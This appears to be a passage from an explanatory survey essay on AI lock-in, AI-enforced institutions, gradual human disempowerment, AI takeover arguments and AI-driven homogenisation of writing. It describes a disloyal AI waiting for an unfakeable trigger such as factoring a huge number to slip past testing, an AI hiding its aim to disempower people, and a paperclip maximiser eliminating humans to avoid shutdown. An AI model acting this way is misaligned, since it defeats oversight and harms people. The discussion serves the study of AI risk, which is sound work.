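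Such checks answer much of Hanson's objection because they don't require a separate module for values, but they have gaps. Testers can only try situations they can create, so a disloyal system could wait for something that is easy to recognise but practically impossible to fake, such as the factors of an enormous number. Supervision and inspection might catch such a system, but nobody knows how readable the inner workings of an AGI will be. The authors are less certain about this part than about storage. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to, but admit that they can't rule out every possible source.

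An error that nobody notices is a harder problem. Suppose a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument for creating a new kind of mind that seems to hold twice as much happiness for the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all its AI systems share a weakness in reasoning that keeps them from seeing the error. Every copy approves the argument, whatever order the evidence comes in, and from then on the civilisation puts its resources into something its founders never wanted.

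Voting only removes errors that differ between voters. The most extreme proposed remedy is for the institution to prevent all reasoning that could plausibly change its values, which would mean halting progress in philosophy. It isn't clear how a filter could recognise all such reasoning without having the same weakness. Questions about how to use a new technology safely are often partly philosophical, so the institution might also have to give up much technological progress.

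This objection weakens the claim that an institution could pursue its goal faithfully much more than the claim that it could last. A civilisation that has made such a mistake may be just as secure as one that hasn't, with other futures just as far out of reach. But the objection is a strong reason not to lock in a detailed goal on purpose. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill warns that fixing today's best guesses for ever could lock in errors we can't yet see.

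If moral reflection leads everyone to much the same goal, the future is also less variable than the authors suppose. They acknowledge that, in that case, only institutions that refused to think about certain questions could lock in a wide variety of values.

### Suppressing revolt and surviving disasters

The remaining steps assume what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of loyal AI systems, and tries to stay in control. These are large assumptions, and anyone who grants them has already accepted most of this part of the argument.

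Past rulers have depended on soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. An institution run by AI would not need them, so a general strike would not threaten it. People could harm it only by acting against it, and it could watch for that. In the extreme case, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person.

The authors argue that using AI to watch everyone around the clock would be affordable, but this depends on further progress in hardware or on AGI making the world much richer, both of which they expect. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100s, a type of AI chip, which together were probably at least as fast as a human brain. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost $87,600 a year. Watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's economic output at the time. The price of computing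 has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. A 300-fold fall would reduce the annual cost to $2.3 trillion, while a sixfold fall would leave it at well over $100 trillion.

Less surveillance might be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power, or leaving to settle uncontrolled parts of space. The main uncertainty in the paper is about cybersecurity, since a hack could do more damage in a world where power is highly centralised. The paper also points out that an institution could prevent revolutions without silencing people. It could be immune to coups and still let the population change its laws by voting.

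Natural disasters are the last threat on Earth to consider. Ord (2020) put the existential risk from all natural causes at around 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed the same every century, humanity's chance of surviving ten million years would be less than 1 in 10,000. To last that long, an institution would need to be much better at surviving natural disasters than humanity is now.

Advanced AI could probably preserve an outcome through natural disasters that would otherwise end it. Diseases do not infect computers, and large asteroids and supervolcanoes do most of their global damage by filling the sky with dust, which kills plants and the animals that depend on them. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story, a supervolcano ends a totalitarian regime, but an automated version of that regime might continue even if no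 people survived.

In one to two billion years, the ageing sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so an institution would have to move into space to last longer than that. It might then meet aliens as powerful as itself, though probably not for billions of years. The authors are especially confident that an institution could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by giving up all growth and change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it is more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years.

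### Rulers who could change course

MacAskill largely accepts this argument, but he dislikes the term "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. Ord, for example, describes lock-in as a situation where key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. MacAskill thinks that a definition based on what is possible leaves out cases that are central to the worry, such as a dictator who controls the whole world and could free everyone, but never will because he is content with things as they are.

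The term also suggests that society stops changing. MacAskill gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence is created. In either case the system of government might change dramatically over the following centuries, but the initial result could still affect how good the future is. He therefore uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have failed to happen, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change the value of the future.

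The substantive disagreement is small. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* is about what is likely, so it already covers the contented dictator, and MacAskill calls it the best one he knows. But his objection shows that humanity's future can become very narrow even while one person still has every option open.

MacAskill adds several mechanisms to those above, some of which give people more control over the future. Digital minds do not age, and advances in medicine might stop humans from ageing too. He imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training a close imitation of it, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would remove both the succession problem and the risk of a coup, so it is much more worrying than a dictator who merely lives longer.

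Even people who chose to die could pass on their values exactly, by designing the next generation. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen. A dictator who could design his subjects would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support him. A free society might also design its children to share its moral views, with the best intentions, and so lose one of the ways moral views have improved.

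People might also modify themselves. A religious believer could choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence, and a party loyalist could make their loyalty irrevocable. MacAskill expects that social pressure could extend this beyond fanatics, for example by pushing people to make themselves permanently horrified by views their community condemns. Some preferences make people want to keep them. Someone who chose to want to obey a particular teacher, and to go on wanting it, would have no wish to undo the change.

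Other developments would make such plans less likely to be disrupted. Invention would slow and eventually stop at technological maturity, when society has discovered all the major technologies. Better forecasting would prevent many of the mistakes that cause rulers to lose power. If power became concentrated in a few hands, there would also be less competition to force change. A world dictator could in theory reflect deeply and decide to step down, but he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed. MacAskill also thinks people who seek this sort of power are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic.

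He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that a long period of change can end, but it doesn't show that history has permanent states to settle into, as the wheel has slots.

### What if no one wins?

The strongest versions of the argument so far have involved a single dominant power. In 2022, Hanson objected that "foom" was the only scenario MacAskill had offered that seemed remotely capable of producing one. In this scenario, a single AI rapidly improves itself until it can overpower everyone else. Hanson doubts that anything like this will happen.

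Beren Millidge, in his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop (2025), gives reasons to expect many competing AI systems rather than a single dominant one. Most returns in the real world seem to diminish, so greater intelligence may not let one system get far ahead of the rest. He also notes that plankton compete fiercely in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single species has replaced all the others. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. Millidge compares this to politics, where people form coalitions against anyone who seems likely to take over.

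The comparison depends on the competitors being fairly evenly matched, as Millidge recognises. He thinks coalitions matter when one competitor is stronger than any other but weaker than the rest combined. MacAskill expects the leader to overtake the rest combined. He argues that if AI speeds up its own development, growth could be so fast that even a small lead would soon become decisive. They disagree about how quickly returns to intelligence diminish, and the question is unsettled.

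But MacAskill's argument doesn't depend on a single winner. Two rival countries could sign a treaty and build their armies and police from AI systems that would enforce it indefinitely, provided each side could verify how the other's systems worked. Or defence could gain a lasting advantage over attack, so that no one could take territory from anyone else. Past defensive advantages, such as those of castles and trenches, were temporary, but MacAskill thinks space may be different. An attacker would have to move resources across light-years in full view of the defender, who could keep moving targets around, surround the star system with dust that would destroy fast-moving ships, or threaten to ruin everything worth capturing. He thinks it more likely than not that a star system's defender would have the advantage, though he isn't confident.

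In that case, whoever got each star system first could keep it. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies, so this could begin surprisingly soon. If star systems went to whoever reached them first, the most powerful groups at that moment would own nearly everything from then on, and if governments auctioned them, the richest groups would.

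MacAskill does not count permanent borders alone as lock-in, because ideas could still spread across them. Even competition could narrow the future. Millidge suggests that AI systems competing on roughly equal terms might develop kindness, fairness and cooperation for the same reasons that humans did. That prospect is hopeful, but it would mean that very different starting points lead to similar values.

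### Lock-in escape velocity

A new regime would probably not have all these technologies at first, but MacAskill thinks it might not need to. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure their power for 10 years. They could use that time to find ways of staying for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The name comes from the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine adds to life expectancy faster than they age, even if no single treatment can yet keep anyone alive for ever.

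Some invented numbers show how much difference this could make. A regime with a 5% chance of falling each decade has a half-life of about 135 years. If the periods double in length instead, the regime has a 5% chance of falling in its first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 5% in the next 40, and so on. It then has a 36% chance of surviving 20 periods, or about 10.5 million years. If the risk also halves each period, from 5% to 2.5% to 1.25% and so on, the regime has about a 90% chance of never falling.

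| Risk of falling | Chance of lasting 200 years | Chance of lasting 10.5 million years | Chance of lasting for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every decade | 36% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 5% in each period, with periods doubling | 80% | 36% | 0 |
| Periods doubling and risk halving | 91% | 90% | 90% |

The last column follows from a condition that MacAskill gives in a footnote. If h(t) is the risk of falling per year at time t, the chance of lasting until time T is exp(−∫<sub>0</sub><sup>T</sup> h(t) dt). For a regime to have any chance of lasting forever, the total risk over all time must be finite, which requires h(t) to fall faster than 1/t. In the second row, h(t) falls only about as fast as 1/t, so the total grows without limit, but slowly enough that the regime has an even chance of lasting about 117,000 years and a one-in-four chance of lasting 1.4 billion.

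These figures depend heavily on the starting risk. If it were 20% per period instead of 5%, the chance of getting through 20 doubling periods would be about 1%. The figures also assume that the regime can keep extending its hold, which is the point in dispute. The twentieth period lasts 5.2 million years, so a 5% risk over that period is about one in 100 million per year, a hundredth of Ord's estimate for natural catastrophes alone. The regime would have to keep the risk that low while any remaining opponents looked for ways to overthrow it.

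Even so, the idea implies that lock-in is easier to start than it first appears. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar process, in which an institution first invests in lasting a few decades and then gradually in lasting for centuries. Its founders would not need to start with the final technology or a complete list of values. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill adds that bad forms of lock-in could happen gradually without a grand plan, and that short pauses could likewise accumulate into a long period of reflection.

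He thinks it is probably already possible to reach escape velocity. His example is the American Founders, some of whose values have survived in modified form for about 250 years. If the United States led the way to superintelligence and built AI-enforced institutions on liberal principles, the Founders would have influenced the far future without having any of the technology described above. This is possible, but a lot would have to go right along the way. The Founders could not have known that their country would become a great power, let alone that it might build superintelligence.

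### From feasible to likely

None of this shows that anyone will lock anything in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could not later change. But they also give reasons to expect attempts. Some past dictators seem to have wanted lasting influence, a libertarian group might want permanent protections for individual freedom, and many people might want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. If AGI made decades' worth of wars and upheavals happen within a few years, leaders might need far more stable institutions to stay alive, and extending that stability might then take little extra effort.

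A more general argument is that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. This is valid as long as the chance stays above zero, but it gives no estimate of when that would happen.

MacAskill goes further, and thinks events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have persistent effects of this sort. When he wrote, forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition. He expects explosive technological progress to follow AGI, which would concentrate power and let the people holding it live long enough to benefit from keeping it. He thinks they would try to keep it, as rulers usually have. In 1209, for example, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

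History gives better evidence that rulers want to make their values permanent than that they can. MacAskill also mentions Mary I, who burned Protestants and ordered the English to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Both queens wanted to settle England's religion permanently, but Mary's attempt failed as soon as she died. Whether AI would let a future ruler succeed depends on the steps above, especially reliable alignment and one group gaining a decisive lead.

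MacAskill also expects the variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely its possible values are spread around their average, to fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. He does not derive the figure from a model, so it is best to treat it as a personal judgement. Since the figure is an average, it would fit a one-in-three chance that everything important gets settled this century and a two-in-three chance that nothing does.

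Variance falls when good outcomes become secure as well as when bad ones do, so a fall of a third does not mean that a third of the future's value will be lost. In the earlier example with five invented outcomes, the variance starts at 1,384. The takeover reduces it to about 80, and the treaty, which rules out extinction and dictatorship, reduces it to 600. A fall of a third could come from events like the takeover, events like the treaty, or a mixture of both.

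## Would the loss come in one event or build up gradually?

Lock-in could follow a sudden seizure of power or a slow decline in human influence. The speed affects how much warning people would get and what they could still do about it.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive hypothesis from an accumulative one. Under the decisive hypothesis, superintelligent AI causes an existential catastrophe in one abrupt, large-scale event. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many less severe disruptions weaken society's resilience over a long period, until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse.

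She compares how the two would work by looking at how damage spreads, how closely society's systems depend on AI, and what kind of feedback operates:

| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of damage | One AI's actions cascade rapidly through the whole of society | Local harms build on each other across sectors, often after a delay |
| Dependence on AI | The AI can reach every important system | Only some critical systems depend on AI |
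| Feedback | The AI keeps reinforcing its own objectives, and human checks are absent or powerless | AI systems, markets, governments and the public all affect one another |

Her example of a decisive catastrophe is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which is similar to his hypothetical machine that turns the solar system into a calculating device. The maximiser takes over factories, supply chains and energy grids to make as many paperclips as possible, and gets rid of people because they might switch it off.

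To illustrate the accumulative hypothesis, she describes a "perfect storm" in 2035, which she calls MISTER, after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, deepfakes are almost impossible to detect. Criminals use AI to break into household devices and link them into networks that can attack infrastructure, and small laboratories use it to develop pathogens. Constant surveillance makes people censor themselves, and AI helps create financial products whose dangers are hard to see. Society survives each of these problems separately. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people no longer trust what they are told. Governments are too busy with their own crises to work together, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

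Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before, yet humanity survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and the world did recover from the worst disruption of the pandemic. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who claims a collapse would be irreversible has to show why the survivors would permanently lose the ability to reorganise, even into institutions unlike today's. The MISTER scenario doesn't show this. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less likely than the decisive one, but she agrees that it needs more support and suggests testing it with computer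 simulations.

### How people could stop being needed

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slow route to the loss that does not require a collapse. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they describe how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. They argue that these systems serve human interests partly because they cannot run without humans.

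Employers would replace workers once AI could do their jobs better or more cheaply, and would later hand over management decisions too. Each replacement might make sense for the company, but together they would leave people with little bargaining power.

In culture, AI would produce more and more of what people read, watch and discuss. Some of it might exploit psychological weaknesses, so ideas could spread widely without doing people any good.

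The state currently needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI profits, it would have little incentive to represent its citizens. It might become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI, in which democratic participation no longer mattered.

A loss in one of these areas would make losses in the others more likely. People without wages pay less tax, which gives the state less reason to listen to them. A state that doesn't need its citizens also has less reason to protect their incomes. AI could also give governments far more influence over culture, which might make it harder for people to organise against either trend.

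Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result would be global and permanent, and could plausibly end in extinction, because a good human life takes a lot of resources and people would no longer have the power to secure them. They also argue that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not prevent this, since an AI that obeys its employer perfectly can still put everyone else out of work.

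People could lose influence even while they still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If such teams are more efficient, but their work reflects different values from the work people would do alone, important work could drift away from human values without any rise in unemployment.

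### Would people let this happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their scenarios, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is unlikely, since disruptive technology has often provoked organised resistance. In 1811 and 1812 the Luddites, English textile workers, smashed power looms, and in the Swing Riots of the 1830s farm workers smashed threshing machines. He sees early signs of similar resistance today in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the Writers Guild of America's demands for protection from AI. Many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites were.

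He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over the economy, while the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Countries could therefore adopt AI at different speeds and with different results.

This is a good reason to doubt that people would stay passive, but it is not strong evidence that they would win. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Screenwriters can bargain because studios still need scripts from people. The theory of gradual disempowerment describes how people would lose that kind of leverage, so resistance would have to succeed while they still had something to withhold.

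In online discussions of the paper, critics have also suggested that people could live on shares in AI companies, or on payments funded by taxing AI. This would replace lost wages, but only as long as a state that no longer needed its citizens kept enforcing their property rights and paying them. Others say that people with wise and loyal AI advisers would ask where things were heading and change course. That depends on who asks, and on whether they would follow advice to, say, completely reform their own government.

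Other critics expect power to end up with a few people, or with AI that has seized it, instead of being gradually lost by everyone. If a few owners of AI kept control, humanity would still have some influence, but nearly everyone would have lost theirs. The difference might be small for most people, but it would matter a great deal for prevention. A few owners could decide to share their power, which would not be possible if nobody controlled the system.

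### Would AI try to take over?

The case for a sudden takeover is also disputed. A well-known version by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has six premises about what will happen by 2070. The first two are that building powerful AI agents will become possible and affordable, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. The third is that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. The last three are that some misaligned agents will seek power over people, that this problem will grow until humanity is completely disempowered, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

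In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) questions the inference that misaligned AI would seek power on that scale. That inference usually rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as power and resources, are useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but points out that money is useful to him too, and it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Supporters of the takeover argument would have to show that many AI agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, a claim he calls "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit".

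The argument for an AI takeover requires more than ordinary misalignment. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would expect it to conquer the world for that reason. The AI must either hardly mind disempowering people or want something else so much that the harm doesn't deter it.

Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One system that researchers trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys instead. Thorstad thinks such crude errors are less likely in a system trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge. He asked GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

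That exchange is weak evidence about takeover. It shows that a model can answer a direct question correctly, but not how a more capable agent would behave during a long task with real tools and little supervision. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have a reason to hide it. His stronger, more general point is that the usefulness of power does not by itself show that an agent would sacrifice humanity to get it. But he claims only that the leading arguments fail to prove Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, so a takeover could still be likely enough to worry about.

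Even if Thorstad is right, gradual disempowerment could still happen, because it requires employers and governments to keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option, not power-seeking AI. Jedlička's objection applies better to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden takeover, since a movement that takes years to organise would be little help against a takeover that lasts a week.

### Three dates for one catastrophe

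The date of a catastrophe can mean when the harm became visible, when recovery became impossible, or when anyone could have known that recovery was impossible. With AI, these dates could be many years apart, whereas in a large asteroid impact they might be close together.

In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that people planning their work on AI risk should care most about the point of no return, which he defines as the day when people working to reduce AI risk "lose the ability to significantly reduce" it. That day might come years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI.

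Kokotajlo gives three ways this could happen:

- A company is about to deploy a superhuman AI that nobody knows how to align, and others will soon be able to copy it, so stopping one company would not help.
- Less general AI systems spread through the economy faster than safety research advances, and too many businesses and politicians depend on them to turn back.
- AI becomes so good at persuasion that society splits into entrenched factions, which can no longer take the risk seriously together.

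Kokotajlo later added that most of the risk from AI seems to come from cases where the point of no return arrives before the world economy starts growing noticeably faster. If so, an economic boom would be a poor warning sign, because it would probably come too late.

Like lock-in, passing the point of no return is not bad in itself, because people might permanently hand control to an AI that happens to have excellent goals.

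An invented example shows how the three dates can differ when people lose influence gradually. In 2030, people do all the work that society depends on, and their share then falls by five percentage points a year. A general strike could force the government to reverse the change as long as people still do at least 40% of this work, but nobody knows the threshold, and a strike takes six years to organise.

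| Year | Share of essential work done by people | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 100% | AI begins to replace people |
| 2036 | 70% | Last year in which people could start organising and still succeed |
| 2038 | 60% | Wages fall sharply, and people start to organise |
| 2042 | 40% | Last year in which a strike would work |
| 2044 | 30% | The strike takes place and fails |

The loss becomes irreversible in 2036, the harm becomes visible in 2038, and the first strong evidence that it is too late to reverse it comes in 2044. Nothing dramatic happens in 2036. Most people still have work, and calling it the year of the catastrophe would sound absurd.

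Slow change gives people time to correct course only if they notice the harm early enough and can act on it. In this example, the share falls from 60%, when the harm first becomes visible, to 40%, when a strike can last be effective, in four years, but people need six years to organise. If the share fell by 2.5 points a year, they would have eight years and could succeed. They could also succeed at the original speed if they needed only three years to organise, or if they noticed the harm by 2036.

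A takeover can also become unstoppable before it happens. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours describes *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, as an account of how AGI could arrive by 2027 and AI could take over by 2030. In such a scenario, the decision that makes the takeover unstoppable might come well before 2030 and look like an ordinary product launch at the time.

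### Is it better to speak of a closing future?

Since the loss may have no obvious date, one might describe the danger as the closing of humanity's future instead of a catastrophic event. This description has an advantage for slow losses. Suppose the expected value of the future falls by 10% a year for twenty years. No single year's loss would count as an existential catastrophe, even at the lower threshold of 50% that Greaves allows, but by the end 88% of the value would be gone. Her definition can still cover this case if the "event" is the whole twenty-year decline, though few people would call that an event.

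In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord seems to rule out such a reading by taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events" that is bad overall. Kasirzadeh thinks this commits Ord to sudden disasters, but a decisive moment need not be sudden or even noticeable. In the example, the year 2036 was decisive. Kokotajlo mentions Ord as someone who already appreciates the importance of the point of no return, so Ord's view may leave more room for slow catastrophes than Kasirzadeh suggests.

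Her own accumulative scenario also ends with an event, the cyberattack on the power grids. If society could still have recovered its resilience before the attack, then the attack was the decisive moment, because it closed off the better futures. If earlier damage had already made a collapse inevitable, the attack only determined when the collapse happened.

Jedlička gives another reason to expect abrupt changes along a gradual path. He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people cause because they expect transformative AI. He compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A slow loss of jobs could lead to a revolution or a war between countries, even if the technology improved only gradually.

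Describing extinction as a loss of options adds very little. If a machine killed everyone in a day, that would be a single event, and that description would leave out the most important part, which is that everyone died. A sudden takeover that left people alive would also be an event, but there the idea of lost options helps explain why it would be so serious.

Sienicki and Sienicki have a more useful way to divide the possibilities. On one route, AI contributes to a disaster on the scale of civilisation, and humanity fails to survive or recover. On the other, people transfer important decisions to AI, lose meaningful influence, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back, possibly while remaining healthy and rich. They express the total probability of an existential outcome like this:

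P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E and not C)

Here E is an existential outcome, C is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding every existential outcome if the disaster happens. They do not estimate these numbers. Suppose the disaster has a 10% chance of happening, and humanity would then have an 80% chance of avoiding every existential outcome. The chance of a disaster that leads to an existential outcome is 2%. If there is also a 3% chance of an existential outcome without any such disaster, the total risk is 5%, and someone who looked only for disasters would miss more than half of it.

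The formula separates outcomes by whether there is a disaster, not by how quickly they happen. An AI that took control of every government overnight without hurting anyone would belong in the second term, along with a decline lasting decades. "Closing" describes well what these outcomes have in common, but each one still needs its own explanation of how it would happen. Stopping a bloodless takeover might require better computer security this year, while stopping a slow decline might require changes to taxes and employment law over several decades.

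### How to tell a temporary loss from a permanent one

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish people's influence at a given time from their chance of losing it for good, because a society might delegate nearly everything to AI and still be able to take it back. They also warn that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Showing that a loss is permanent requires evidence of what would keep preventing recovery.

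*Who's in Charge?* distinguishes the "situational disempowerment" it studies from gradual disempowerment, which would be more permanent, structural and pervasive. Someone who relies too much on a chatbot can stop using it, but they would find it much harder to avoid such a system if their employer, bank and government all used one to make decisions and offered no alternative.

The most direct way to find out whether a loss is reversible is to try to reverse it. A city could stop using AI in its benefits office for a month to see whether the staff can still do the work. A parliament could pass a law that AI companies oppose and see whether it takes effect. If these attempts succeed, people still have influence in those areas. They may not have it elsewhere, since a government that lets people change the benefits rules might never let them change who controls the army.

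Repeating such trials and recording their length and cost would also help. So would tracking how many people can still run essential services without AI, how long it would take to train more, and how much government revenue comes from human work. If people's share of the work fell but they could restore it as quickly as before, the loss would look reversible. If each attempt to restore it took longer than the last while the number of trained people kept falling, it would be reasonable to fear that a point of no return was close.

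A failed attempt is harder to interpret. The strike of 2044 might have failed because people no longer had enough leverage, or because the organisers chose a bad week. Several well-organised attempts that failed because of the same obstacle would be much better evidence, especially if that obstacle was likely to get worse with time. For example, if people couldn't keep the electricity on without the AI systems they were trying to remove, and those systems controlled the training of any replacements, waiting another ten years would probably not help.

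## Does today's AI already reduce the variety of what people write, believe and study?

AI might lead people to write, ask about and research more similar things even if they keep their influence over society. In most experiments on writing, people who use AI produce more similar work than people who don't, though the effect is modest and different prompts can undo some of it. The evidence about beliefs and science is harder to interpret, and hardly any of it shows whether a loss of variety lasts.

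### Stories that start from the same ideas

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. They randomly offered each writer either no story ideas, one idea, or up to five ideas from the language model GPT-4. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by 8.1% and ratings for usefulness, meaning roughly how publishable a story was, by 9.0%. The less creative writers gained the most.

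Doshi and Hauser measured variety with text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Doshi and Hauser calculated the cosine between each story's arrow and the average arrow of the other stories in its group, then multiplied it by 100.

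Access to one AI idea made stories 0.871 points more similar to each other, and access to five made them 0.718 points more similar. Unaided stories' scores spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range. Stories by writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that the writers stuck to the starting point they were given. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

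Doshi and Hauser assigned people at random, so they have good evidence that AI caused the difference. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites other experiments with similar results. Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays by different people became less diverse when the writers used a model trained to follow instructions, and Anderson and colleagues found that people's ideas also became more alike when they used a language model to come up with them.

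Some larger figures come from comparing human writing with AI writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises work by Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that essays by humans added two to eight times as much to collective variety as essays by GPT-4. This shows what might happen if AI replaced human writers, but not what happens when it helps them. Most of the studies reviewed in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) have this limitation. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) adds that existing studies cover only a few fixed combinations of AI systems, tasks and users, so it is hard to say how large the effect would be elsewhere.

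The kind of variety that disappears also matters. Sourati and colleagues analysed 880,000 texts and found that language models made the style more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that clues to an author's native language in research abstracts have become weaker since language models arrived. The clues weakened further when a single model rewrote all the abstracts, although this is an upper bound because real authors use AI more selectively. Losing stylistic variety can matter to readers, and to writers who want to sound like themselves. But scientists whose English has become indistinguishable may still disagree about their field, so this is weak evidence that society has fewer ideas to choose from.

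### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that using different AI models would not restore much variety, because the models give similar answers. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, taken from real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family, asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

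For comparison, random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that this baseline is far too easy to beat. Any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and many words, so they will be much more alike than an advertisement for a phone case and an explanation of oxygen. Jiang and colleagues describe the range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

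Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor in which time is a river and another in which it is a thief. They sorted the answers in two ways, by having a language model label the ideas and by clustering the embeddings. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

| Pairs of answers to the same request | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
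|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from the Hivemind study | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, using language-model labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, using embedding clusters | 61% | 32% |

The figures in the first row come from a test with settings meant to make the answers more varied. Even so, the pairs in that row were two to three times as likely to exceed 0.8 as pairs with different ideas. So the models repeat themselves, but much of the original result would appear even if every answer contained a different idea.

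The comparison still lacks human answers. In the new data, 80.5% of 750 metaphors for time used a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, but neither study measured how often they would do so if asked today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

Cosine similarity can also rise because texts share a format or tone, and it is only a modest guide to whether they express the same idea. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) identifies text length as another problem. If AI makes everyone's essays longer, a researcher who doesn't adjust for length might mistake this for a convergence of ideas.

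### Getting variety back

Changing the prompt can make the most common idea less dominant, but may not produce many more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings on 15 models and 12 topics, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The share it couldn't classify roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could easily be chance.

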